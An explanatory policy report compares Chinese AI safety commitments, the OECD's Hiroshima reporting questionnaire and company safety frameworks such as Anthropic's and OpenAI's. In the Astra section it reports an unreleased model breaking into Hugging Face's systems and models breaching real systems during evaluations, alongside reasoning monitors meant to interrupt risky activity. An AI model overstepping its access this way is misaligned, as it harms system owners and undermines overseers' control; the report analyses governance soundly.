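On 26 July, the day the Shanghai conference opened, CAICT and several partners released the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. Despite its name, it is a list of promises, not the kind of safety framework that companies publish about their own models. It keeps the first five promises of December 2024 almost word for word, changes the sixth and adds a seventh.

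The new sixth promise has more to do with dangerous misuse. In Anquan Neican's copy, companies commit to assess how people might abuse AI systems in frontier fields and to prevent abuse in "high-risk scenarios". The text does not specify these fields or scenarios. Concordia AI reported that Yu, the head of CAICT, warned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at the conference session where he helped to present the framework, but none of these appears in the text.

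The revision also removed the closest the commitments came to mentioning the danger of people losing control of an AI system. In December the companies had promised to study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in frontier applications, with agents and robots as examples. The new version omits "uncontrollable elements" and the examples. A company that follows the new wording would look harder at malicious users and might pay less attention to a system that misbehaves on its own.

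Under the seventh promise, companies agree to join international discussions on AI safety and share their experience of identifying and controlling risks. They also agree to explain AI to the public and provide training, partly to narrow the gap between those who benefit from AI and those who don't.

The new text appeared in the name of the members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, laboratories and state institutes that includes CAICT. The text's international emphasis fits this network, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, confirmed at the conference that the government supports the network. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the government probably did so mainly to take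 part in global discussions, and that the leadership's immediate priority was economic growth through AI. As of 2025 the network had no staff or budget of its own, according to AI Frontiers, so any work with companies would fall to CAICT.

### A second round or a work plan

AI Frontiers treated the framework as a second round of commitments and said DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from it. If this is right, one of China's leading developers made safety promises in December 2024 and declined to renew them seven months later, which would be a bad sign.

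Others dispute this, saying companies had nothing to sign yet because the framework is the alliance's plan for its next stage of work. They also say that DeepSeek was among the companies that disclosed their practices that same month. CAICT's report doesn't name the 18 companies, so this can't be confirmed from the report.

The documents mostly support the second account about signatures. The framework's published text lists no companies. It opens in the name of the network's members, and the founding members were all universities, laboratories or institutes. CAICT said it would work with "signatory companies" to put the framework into practice, but this probably refers to those that signed the December text. There is no sign that DeepSeek withdrew from that text. CAICT still counted 22 signatories in January 2026, the original 17 plus the five newcomers.

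Concordia AI reasonably calls the framework an updated version of the commitments. It is a set of promises in the first person plural, most of them the same as before. It has no tasks or dates, so "work plan" is a poor description. The label matters less than whether the 22 companies accept the changes, which is unclear. A company that signed in December 2024 has not clearly promised to assess misuse in high-risk scenarios, and CAICT's report of January 2026 still describes the disclosures in terms of the original six promises. CAICT could settle this by publishing a list of the companies that accept the new wording.

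### How CAICT turned practices into guidance

When CAICT asked companies for disclosures, it planned to produce a guide to good practice. Its January 2026 report is the closest thing to that guide. The report groups its advice by line of work (management or technology) and by three stages in the life of an AI system. The table below lists the main recommendations.

| Stage | Management | Technology |
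|---|---|---|
| Development | Decide what the model is for and how much risk is acceptable; assess its likely effects on people and society before work begins | Check and clean the training data; train the model to respond safely; red-team it; test for false statements and deception |
| Deployment | Install systems locally in sensitive fields such as finance and medicine; test settings and safeguards before launch | Secure the servers, software and code; block harmful requests; limit what agents can do |
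| Use | Build risk checks into everyday work; complete the safety assessments that Chinese rules require; label AI-generated content | Control access; add watermarks; monitor for incidents and for users who become emotionally dependent |

Some of this advice is specific enough to use. To test for false statements, a company should compare the model's answers with a database of reference answers. It should separately check whether an answer contradicts what the user wrote, because a factually correct answer can still be based on a misreading of the question. CAICT also recommends a new risk assessment whenever a system changes significantly. Larkfield, the hypothetical company that trained its model for another month after red teaming, would probably have had to assess it again.

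CAICT also recommends that companies have written procedures, a specialist team and regular internal audits, which is closer to general management advice. It doesn't say how senior the team's leader should be or whether the team should be able to stop a launch, a power that Jang and colleagues had treated as central in their study of South Korean companies.

CAICT observes that large companies usually put AI safety under one business department, although managing AI involves engineers, lawyers and IT staff across the whole group. It says a small department struggles to coordinate them. A company could therefore accurately disclose that its safety team has a named leader and a clear list of duties, even if the team has no influence over the department that builds the model.

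The report also adapts its advice to five industries. For finance, it describes a four-level scale of AI autonomy, which companies combine with an assessment of how closely each use affects customers' money. An AI system that schedules work in a coal mine has to give its confidence and main reasons for each decision, and a second check compares the decision with fixed safety rules. These examples go well beyond the commitments, which have only a few words on industries.

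It is difficult to tell how much of the guidance came from the disclosures. Both cover team structures, red teaming and emergency response, but CAICT does not trace any recommendation to one of the 43 practices. It also drew on its own earlier reports, academic papers and the published policies of foreign companies. CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, among other organisations, for their help. Their involvement probably made the advice more practical, but it also means that some of the companies that signed the promises helped with the guidance on how to keep them.

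### What the company examples reveal

The report includes short examples from several signatories. CAICT does not say whether the examples come from the July disclosures, so they are best read as a sample of what these companies are willing to make public.

| Company | Practice | Closest promise |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | Internal guidelines on the risks of AI infrastructure, of providing AI services and of using them | Risk management |
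| Alibaba | Compliance points on personal data, content, model safety and intellectual property, across a product's life | Risk management |
| Tencent | A tool that checks 30 kinds of AI software component for vulnerabilities | Infrastructure security |
| iFlytek | Code audits and simulated break-ins on its training platform, model interfaces and administration pages | Infrastructure security |
| Ant Group | Filters that classify the subject, intent and emotion of conversations with its financial assistant | Model safety in general |

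The iFlytek example is among the more informative because it specifies which systems the company's testers attacked and what they were looking for, including ways to reach data without permission. It doesn't include how many serious flaws the testers found or how long iFlytek took to fix them, which an outside security expert could reasonably ask.

CAICT gives the title of China Mobile's guidelines, but a reader can't tell whether they have ever led the company to delay or change a product.

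None of the five examples describes an evaluation dataset. The closest the report comes is saying that a tool from Ant Group's technology subsidiary, which detects faked faces in financial services, was more than 98% accurate on several test datasets. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the datasets contained. If 98% of the test images were genuine, a detector that called every image genuine would score 98% and never catch a fake. A useful disclosure would give the share of fakes the tool missed, the share of genuine customers it rejected, and the origin of the images.

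CAICT reports that companies differ widely in their ability to test their own models, and that results from different institutions are hard to compare because there are no agreed methods or datasets. Its safety benchmark, with more than a million test items, is one attempt to provide a common measure.

### Plans to test what companies report

In its July 2025 statement, CAICT said it would put the framework into practice through further disclosure and "test verification". CAICT gives slightly more detail on this in the January 2026 report, proposing that the industry test companies' practices through self-regulatory pledges, trials in controlled environments and cooperation with third parties. One purpose would be to ensure that companies' disclosures are true and that the measures work.

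CAICT describes this as a future task and does not mention having checked any of the existing disclosures. It gives no start date and does not say who would choose the testers or what would happen to a company that failed. As its example, it cites Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, in which companies from several countries had their AI systems tested under a common framework and the organisers published a report on shared problems and good practices.

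Some claims are easier to test than others. If a company says that its model refuses requests for help with fraud, a tester can send the model a thousand such requests and count the refusals. CAICT has the skills for this, since its tests have found false statements in more than 10% of the outputs of language models. But prompting a model cannot show whether the company red-teamed it before release or whether the company's safety leader approved the launch. Checking those claims would require dated records from inside the company. Checking the promises on data and infrastructure would also require inside access, because a tester cannot learn from talking to a chatbot whether the company encrypts its users' files.

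There is little public evidence of a second disclosure round in 2026. CAICT's January report gives the same totals, 22 signatories and 43 practices, that Concordia AI had found on the website six months earlier. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review by experts from many countries, referred to voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies, according to China Daily, a count that leaves out the five signatories added in 2025. None of the headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* from May to October 2026 mentions new disclosures under the commitments. A round could have taken place without making a headline, and CAICT may have collected answers that it hasn't published.

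Companies have had new things to report. The newsletter's headline of 15 October 2026 mentions a new safety department at ByteDance, which owns TikTok and whose cloud subsidiary, Volcano Engine, was one of the first 17 signatories. The first promise of December 2024 covers this kind of change. In a new round, CAICT could ask ByteDance who leads the department, how many people work there and whether they can stop a release.

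## The G7 reporting questionnaire run by the OECD

The OECD's questionnaire, the Hiroshima reporting framework, covers how organisations apply the G7 code of conduct for advanced AI. The OECD publishes every answer in full under the name of the organisation that wrote it, whereas CAICT condensed the answers of 18 Chinese companies into 43 short entries that reveal little about any one company. Readers can therefore compare Google's answer on red teaming with OpenAI's, although the first round of reports was so uneven that such comparisons were often difficult.

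### The code of conduct and the request to the OECD

The G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) launched the Hiroshima AI Process, or HAIP, at its May 2023 summit in Japan. By the end of that year, the G7 had produced principles for everyone who builds or uses advanced AI and a more detailed code of conduct for developers. The code encourages organisations to take 11 actions over the life of an AI system, including finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly, marking AI-generated content and helping to develop technical standards (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Brookings Institution and Center for Democracy and Technology).

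The code has no list of signatories, so a government that wanted to follow up would not know which companies to ask. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 promised in its Trento Declaration to develop ways of monitoring the code's use. It then asked the OECD to find a suitable method, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD had experience in the field, having published its own AI principles in 2019. But the G7 asked it to monitor only organisations that choose to apply the code, so the OECD cannot require a company to report or to explain why it hasn't.

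The OECD drafted a questionnaire with help from businesses, academics and civil society groups, then tested it between 9 July and 6 September 2024. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part, including AI developers, start-ups, research institutions and firms that audit AI. After the pilot, the G7 and the OECD planned to compare the draft with other reporting schemes, cut duplicated text, build an online form and create a brand for participants. The OECD launched the finished questionnaire in February 2025 with an online platform and a HAIP brand.

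The pilot was less successful at recruiting participants. The list of 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues compiled in late November 2025 includes none from four of the pilot's ten countries (Britain, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland). Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that advised on the questionnaire had submitted a report.

### The seven sections of the questionnaire

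The 2025 version has 39 questions in seven sections, with between two and eight questions in each.

| Section | What an organisation describes |
|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | How it finds, assesses and tests for risks |
| 2. Risk management and information security | What it does about security weaknesses, privacy incidents and similar risks |
| 3. Transparency reporting | Whether it publishes clear information on what its systems can do, where people can use them and where they fail |
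| 4. Organisational governance and incident management | Its governance policies, its risk management and what it tells the public about them |
| 5. Content authentication | How it lets users know that they are dealing with AI-generated content |
| 6. Research and investment | Its research and spending on AI safety and risks to society |
| 7. Human and global interests | How it tries to spread the benefits of AI and help people understand it |

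The first section of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* covers much of what CAICT wanted to know about companies' testing. Organisations first explain how they define or classify AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". They then describe how they identify and evaluate vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse, and how they test a system's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage", for example through red teaming. Next, they answer yes or no on whether they use incident reports to help identify risks.

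The testing question is good because it implies that a model can fail at some point and stay in development. A thorough answer would describe the tests, the results that would stop a release and who makes the decision. But an organisation can also answer that it red-teams all major models, since the wording doesn't require results or examples.

A company would most naturally describe its safety organisation in Section 4. Bogen and colleagues found that many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?" and produced little information about how companies assign responsibility. They suggest asking whether safety teams are independent of product teams, who has authority in high-risk situations, and whether the board provides oversight.

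### From draft to publication

By the time the framework launched in February 2025, at least 13 companies, including Anthropic, had committed to report, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. The deadline was 15 April, which is also the date on Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) on the OECD's current website.

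Each organisation writes its own report. Anthropic's report does not have to name its drafters, but other participants have described the work as a joint effort by technical, legal and executive staff. Several found the process more useful than they had expected because it clarified who was responsible for what. The OECD tells organisations to leave out confidential and proprietary information because it will publish everything they submit.

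The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a page with the rules for submissions, requires an organisation to attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD's staff then check three things:

- the organisation is based in an eligible country;
- it has answered every question;
- its links and other supporting materials are accessible.

The three checks do not assess or verify the substance of a report. The OECD may ask for supporting information that it won't publish, but the rules do not say when. If Larkfield, the hypothetical company with 15 unfixed problems, wrote that it had "addressed" the issues its red team found, its report would pass all three.

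Once the report is online, the organisation's name and logo appear under the HAIP brand. The listing means that the organisation filled in the questionnaire, but it is not an endorsement of the organisation's practices or a certificate that it complies with the code.

The OECD may remove an organisation that gave inaccurate information or acted in a way that conflicts with its report. This is a stronger penalty than anything in the White House or Seoul texts, where a company keeps its place on the list whatever it does. But the OECD doesn't check the substance of reports, so it would probably depend on a journalist, a former employee or a regulator to discover the problem.

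It is less clear whether organisations must update their reports. According to the same page, they must submit a new report at least every 12 months, and the OECD can delist any organisation that misses this deadline. But in its announcement of the revised questionnaire, the OECD (2026) only invites organisations to update their reports annually.

### A general answer and a specific one

Anthropic (2025) answered the first question, on how it defines and classifies risks, with a single sentence referring the reader to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on its website. Its answer to the second question, on how it identifies and evaluates risks, begins by referring the reader to several more sections of the hub by title.

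In the 2026 round, a very small company gave a much more specific answer than Anthropic's about identifying risks. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that this company examines each AI tool for the connections and other tools it can reach, and "what it could do without human action". A reader can check both on any tool the company uses. The two companies answered differently worded questions, because by then there were separate questions for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, but both were explaining how they look for risks.

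The small company does not necessarily manage risk better. Anthropic has published long documents on risk management elsewhere, including its scaling policy, and may have seen no point in repeating them. But a link makes the report depend on a page that the company can rewrite at any time. Someone who wants to know in 2027 how Anthropic classified risks in April 2025 may find only the latest version. The OECD checks that links are accessible, but that does not prevent this problem.

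About a third of the 24 reports linked extensively to outside material. Bogen and colleagues noticed that large firms with a lot of published material did this most, while smaller organisations tended to answer within the report. As a result, companies that face intense public scrutiny and could have given the most detail sometimes gave less in their reports.

Reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and Microsoft's was the longest. Length is a poor guide to how much AI work an organisation does. Anthropic submitted 10 pages, while Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea submitted 14. TELUS Digital, a Canadian technology services company, submitted 43 pages, even though it marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

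The organisations also differed in what they described. Thirteen wrote about practices across the whole company, ten combined company policies with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers, six wrote mainly as users of AI in their own products or services, and the rest took a mixture of approaches. If one company explains how it tests a particular model and another explains its policy on testing, a reader can't tell which tests more.

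### Who reported in the first round

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that reported, along with large Japanese firms such as Fujitsu, NTT and SoftBank. Amazon had committed in February to report but was not on the April list. It submitted a report later in the year. By late November the total had reached 24.

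Nine of the 24 organisations were Japanese and seven were American. None came from Britain, France or Italy, although all three belong to the G7 and France had hosted the summit where the OECD launched the questionnaire. The only South Korean report came from Fayston, so the questionnaire added nothing to what Jang and colleagues had found about Naver, LG and Kakao.

The table below shows nine prominent AI developers. The last column records whether each was on the list of organisations that had promised to use the revised questionnaire, which the OECD (2026) published in May 2026.

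| Developer | Report by late November 2025 | On the May 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 60 pages | Yes |
| OpenAI | 30 pages | Yes |
| Google | 28 pages | No |
| Amazon | 23 pages | Yes |
| Anthropic | 10 pages | No |
| Cohere | None | Yes |
| Mistral AI | None | Yes |
| Meta | None | No |
| xAI | None | No |

Meta and xAI are the most serious absences because both develop advanced models and neither had promised to report in 2026. An organisation can report without promising to first, so the last column is weaker evidence about Google and Anthropic, which had already reported once.

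Only five of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had reported to the OECD by late November: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of the others, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, could not report because they are based in the United Arab Emirates. Bogen and colleagues list it among 13 countries that support the Hiroshima process but whose organisations remain excluded from reporting. Organisations in three of the 13 (Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus) may be able to report because those countries belong to the European Union.

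### What the OECD found in the answers

In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), an analysis of 20 submissions. The OECD's website now describes it as an analysis of 25 reports, but the paper's abstract gives 20, and the other five probably arrived too late to be included.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the analysis, describes varied approaches to identifying risk. Organisations combine measurements with expert judgement, and some assess effects on society as a whole while others look at one application at a time. Larger technology firms focus more on widespread risks and use more advanced evaluation methods. Smaller organisations focus more on risks in their own sector, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier review of the first 19 reports.

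Many organisations reported red teaming and using AI tools to test other AI systems. Some also used "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together. Developers of highly capable models described capability thresholds of the kind Britain suggested in 2023. Most organisations had either added AI to their existing risk management or set up separate arrangements for it, in some cases with board oversight.

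These findings are a reasonable guide to what companies consider normal practice, but the OECD sometimes describes reported practices as established ones. Its summary states that developers of highly capable models "have implemented capability thresholds", but the evidence is only that they reported doing so. The OECD (2025) went further in its press release, which opens by claiming that leading developers are "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The OECD had not verified the substance of the reports behind that claim.

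The summary also uses words such as "many" and "larger technology firms", so a reader cannot tell whether 11 or 18 of the 20 organisations red-team their systems.

### Benefits, costs and gaps

Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants about why they took part. Their account, published by the OECD as *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, describes companies writing for different readers. Some wanted to show governments that they were ready for future regulation, some wrote for business customers, and others wrote for the public or their own employees. Many valued the internal work of agreeing on terms and responsibilities as much as the finished report.

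Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports, interviewed people who had designed or used the questionnaire, and received 110 responses to a survey of people who work on AI. About half of the respondents had heard of the questionnaire but did not know it in detail. The researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so awareness among AI companies in general could be much lower.

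The study supports the claim that reporting helps organisations improve their own internal practices. Reporting could also help business customers learn how a supplier handles incidents before they sign a contract. It is hardest for small companies, which have fewer staff to work out what each question means and often don't know how the maker of the underlying model trained it. They tended to write in detail about their technical strengths and say little about governance.

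The largest gap in the reports was evidence. Companies described red-teaming programmes and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Most did not clearly separate practices they had adopted from those they were planning or trying out, so a reader could easily mistake a plan for a working safeguard. Bogen and colleagues recommend that organisations state which parts of a report an independent auditor has examined, who the auditor was and what the audit found. This would be easy for companies that already pay for audits, and readers could more easily identify the companies that don't.

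The Brookings Institution receives unrestricted donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted reports. By the time the study came out, one of its authors had moved to Amazon's cloud business. The study is nevertheless fairly critical of large developers.

Participants were much less keen on having their answers graded. When the Tokyo researchers presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in June 2025, several people strongly objected that rankings would discourage participation and reward companies for appearances. The objection is reasonable, since a company that admits a weakness could score below one that hides it. But without any judgement of quality, a careful report is listed the same way as a page of links. Outside groups can also score public documents without the companies' agreement.

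### The streamlined version of 2026

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The seven themes stayed the same, and most changes are to the form of the questions. The opening question in the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* no longer gives "unreasonable risks" as an example. It now has tick boxes, including one for organisations that maintain an internal classification of risks, and a line saying which kinds of organisation are best placed to answer. The OECD also removed some questions, but its launch announcement does not list them.

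Several questions now combine checkboxes with written explanations. The OECD can count how many organisations claim a practice, so it should be able to report a number instead of "many", and readers can still see how each organisation describes its work. Checkboxes hide differences in effort, as they did between Larkfield and its competitor, so how informative the reports are depends heavily on how seriously companies take the written explanations.

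Version 2.0 separates model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems into use), so each can focus on the questions that fit its role. The OECD presents this as an extension beyond large model developers, but deployers and very small firms could already take part in 2025, and some did. The change should make reporting less awkward for them. Organisations must still be based in an eligible country.

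Some of the companies that answer the questions also helped write them. Microsoft contributed through an informal task force led by the OECD, according to IT Brief Australia, and Salesforce says it also contributed to the new version. Their experience of the first round was probably useful, but helping write the questions also gave them a chance to argue against ones they would have found uncomfortable.

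When version 2.0 came out, more than 50 organisations had promised to use it, about twice as many as had reported in the first year. Many are French, including Capgemini, Criteo and the Paris transport operator RATP. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026. Even if all 31 came from organisations that had made the promise, at least 20 others in that group had not reported by the end of September.

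The OECD first asked for reports by 1 September 2026 for its next analytical review. It has since announced that reports submitted by 15 January 2027 will inform the review, which it has not yet published. It released early findings in two short posts in November and December 2026.

The second post, on AI agents, is more precise than the 2025 summary. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Twenty of these 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessments of the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to. That low number is worrying, because an agent with access to a company's payment system can do damage that a test of the model alone would miss. The answers are still unverified, but they at least show a gap that the OECD can ask about again next year.

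### How governments recruit participants

Japan started the Hiroshima process and has done the most to promote it. With other G7 countries, it has built up a Friends Group of governments that support the process. The group had grown to 57 countries and one region by January 2026, and it adopted an action plan for 2026 at a meeting in Tokyo in March. A separate Partners Community of 27 international organisations and companies helps these governments and encourages developers to report. Japan's communications ministry announced ten new partners in October 2025, including the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), according to CAIDP's page *Hiroshima AI Process*.

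The ministry also promotes the questionnaire abroad. In February 2026 it hosted a session in New Delhi with the OECD, Microsoft and the Indian technology company Infosys, and three months later Infosys was on the list of organisations that had promised a report. The session may not have been the reason, but companies seem more likely to take part where a government takes an interest. Japan supplied more reports than any other country in the first round, and many French companies appeared once France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0.

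In public, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications uses the results mostly for promotion. Its web page on the subject, *Reporting Framework*, links to the OECD's analysis and highlights the internal benefits that participants reported. The page does not compare the Japanese companies' answers or point out what they left unanswered.

European companies may have a more practical reason to report, because they can reuse material they prepare for regulators. The French AI safety organisation CeSIA compared version 2.0 with the European Union's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that 80% of the questions cover subjects in the European rules, and that 58% of those align strongly or partially with the rules. About 46% of the questionnaire (0.80 × 0.58) therefore aligns at least partially, so a company that already complies would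 save some work but still have plenty to write.

Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers count a meaningful report in a company's favour when they award contracts or funding. This would probably do more to persuade Meta or xAI to submit one than a logo on the OECD's website would. But officials would first have to decide which reports are meaningful, and the OECD's checks would not help them, because a report made up largely of working links can pass.

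## Company safety frameworks as models for others

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is about twice as long as the company's report to the OECD and covers many of the same subjects in more detail, including which dangers the company looks for, how it protects against them and who makes the decisions. Other companies and public bodies copy, cite or measure themselves against some of the 12 frameworks in METR's index. Copying saves a smaller company a lot of work, but it can also spread weak rules or keep a rule in use after the company that wrote it has abandoned it.

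### The parts of a safety framework

A framework starts with risk domains, the kinds of severe harm the company watches for. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of the 12 frameworks, found that biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research were the most common domains. Fewer companies look for models that could copy themselves to other servers, manipulate people on a large scale or deceive their developers. Cohere's framework is unusual because it focuses on everyday harms such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination.

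Within each domain, most companies set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they must strengthen their safeguards. Small differences in wording can affect whether a model reaches the threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold for biology if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta's thresholds depend on how far AI would "uniquely enable" an attack. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical company from earlier, builds a model that helps a novice make a known pathogen when a competitor already sells an equally helpful one. Larkfield's model would reach OpenAI's threshold because the comparison is with 2021 tools, but under Meta's wording Larkfield could argue that its model enables nothing unique.

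A framework should also explain when the company tests its models and how hard the testers try to bring out a model's full abilities. Anthropic (2026) admitted in its public log of changes to its policy that some early tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. A model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge without such techniques might pass with them, so leaving them out can make the model look safer than it is.

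Safeguards mainly protect the model's weights from theft and stop users from misusing the model. Anthropic's protections against weapons misuse include filters on requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters.

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to develop or release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board's members. The company needs approval from both only when it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from competitors' models.

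The remaining parts cover public reporting and how the company may revise the framework. Anthropic's first policy required a round of tests every three months. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. Anthropic argued that the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality tests, and it may well be right. But a company that can relax its rules after missing them has a good deal of control over whether it complies.

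### From a threshold to a release decision

OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra is a clear recent example of a threshold in use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each risk domain, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI may not release it until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". A model reaches Critical if it creates an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI then also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

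The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs* explains what Critical means for cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can develop "functional zero-day exploits", working attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't know about, in multiple well-protected critical systems "without human intervention". It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal.

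On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Astra reaching this level. It had not finished its tests, but it paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also introduced isolated test environments, stronger encryption of Astra's weights, and monitoring of the model's reasoning that could trigger a review or interrupt risky activity.

More restrictions followed on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked them to Astra and to a separate incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by reward) meant to prepare models for release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules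 post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that new monitoring, now mandatory for the most capable training runs, increased the computing power they needed by roughly 20%.

OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. The company announced stronger safeguards for Astra's release and did not treat the finding as a reason to withhold the model.

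The restrictions of 7 August are good evidence that a threshold can change what a company does, because OpenAI linked them to the threshold and imposed them more than three weeks before it was sure. The pauses announced on 18 August are weaker evidence, because the Hugging Face breach would have been a reason to tighten security anyway.

The release decision is much harder for an outsider to judge, because OpenAI decides when risks are "sufficiently minimized" and attaches no number to the phrase. The wording of the threshold also changed slightly in the September announcement, from "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs a person's help once or twice during an attack would meet the second wording but not the first, though the change was probably only meant to make the English plainer.

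OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework while applying it. The company said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds from a document that largely dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### Four frameworks compared

The table below compares four frameworks. The entries for Google DeepMind and Naver come from METR's December 2025 comparison, so they would not include later changes.

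| Part | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Naver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons |
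| Thresholds | One for each domain, with two for weapons | High and Critical | "Critical Capability Levels" | None |
| Timing of assessments | Every 3–6 months, with extra analysis for much more capable models | Schedule included | Schedule included | Schedule included |
| Safeguards | Current weapons protections, plus company goals; tougher standards are recommendations to the industry | Before release at High; during development too at Critical | For model weights and for release | For release only |
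| Duty to stop | In two scenarios that depend on competitors | Release or development, until safeguards are sufficient | Release and development | Release only |
| Decisions and oversight | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust in some cases | An internal safety advisory group approves the descriptions of each threat | Oversight arrangements included | Oversight arrangements included |
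| Public reports | Risk Reports, with redactions | Reports on capabilities and safeguards at each launch | No separate entry in METR's comparison | No separate entry in METR's comparison |
| Revision | Board approves; nine versions since 2023 | Rewrite announced in August 2026 | Updates planned | Updates planned |

Anthropic's list has no threshold for cyberattacks, although METR recorded that the company's 2025 policy covered cyber operations. The gap is surprising because Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its models had breached real systems during evaluations. The company can still discuss cyberattacks in its Risk Reports, but the policy doesn't require it to.

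Naver promises to hold back a release in some circumstances but has no capability thresholds, so an outsider would struggle to predict when it would do so.

A precise threshold can be difficult to write. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for AI to double the rate of AI progress. Anthropic gives an example in which a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes its use three times as efficient:

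3 × 3 = 9

Twice the rate means two such years of progress in one, and because the gains multiply, the total is 81 and not 18:

9 × 9 = 81

The doubling also has to be plausibly due to automation rather than, for example, extra staff or computing power. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026. It now excludes cases where AI speeds up research but other factors slow it by as much, so overall progress stays steady. Anthropic concedes that the threshold has been hard to make measurable. Another company could easily copy the definition, but it would also need a way to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help.

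### Counting common practice and choosing good practice

There are two main public attempts to describe what a framework should contain. In one, METR's staff sorted passages from the 12 frameworks under nine headings and recorded which companies had a passage under each.

| Element | Frameworks | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on release | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
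| Plan for updates | 12 | None |
| Security of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Testing of full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

The elements found in every framework are mostly easy to promise. METR counts an intention to set up oversight as accountability, and planning to update a document takes almost no effort. Fewer frameworks include the elements that could force a company to stop work or to examine its model at its most dangerous.

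If Larkfield copied only the three universal elements, it could truthfully claim to follow practices found in every published framework, but it would have no thresholds, no testing schedule and no circumstances in which it had to stop. It could instead copy the toughest passage that METR quotes under each heading, which would make its framework stricter than any of the 12. METR quotes the companies without ranking them, so Larkfield could use its comparison either way.

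METR introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, so it is not a detached observer. It also offers to help companies that are considering a framework and has written example drafts, which its *Published company policies* describes as "illustrative only".

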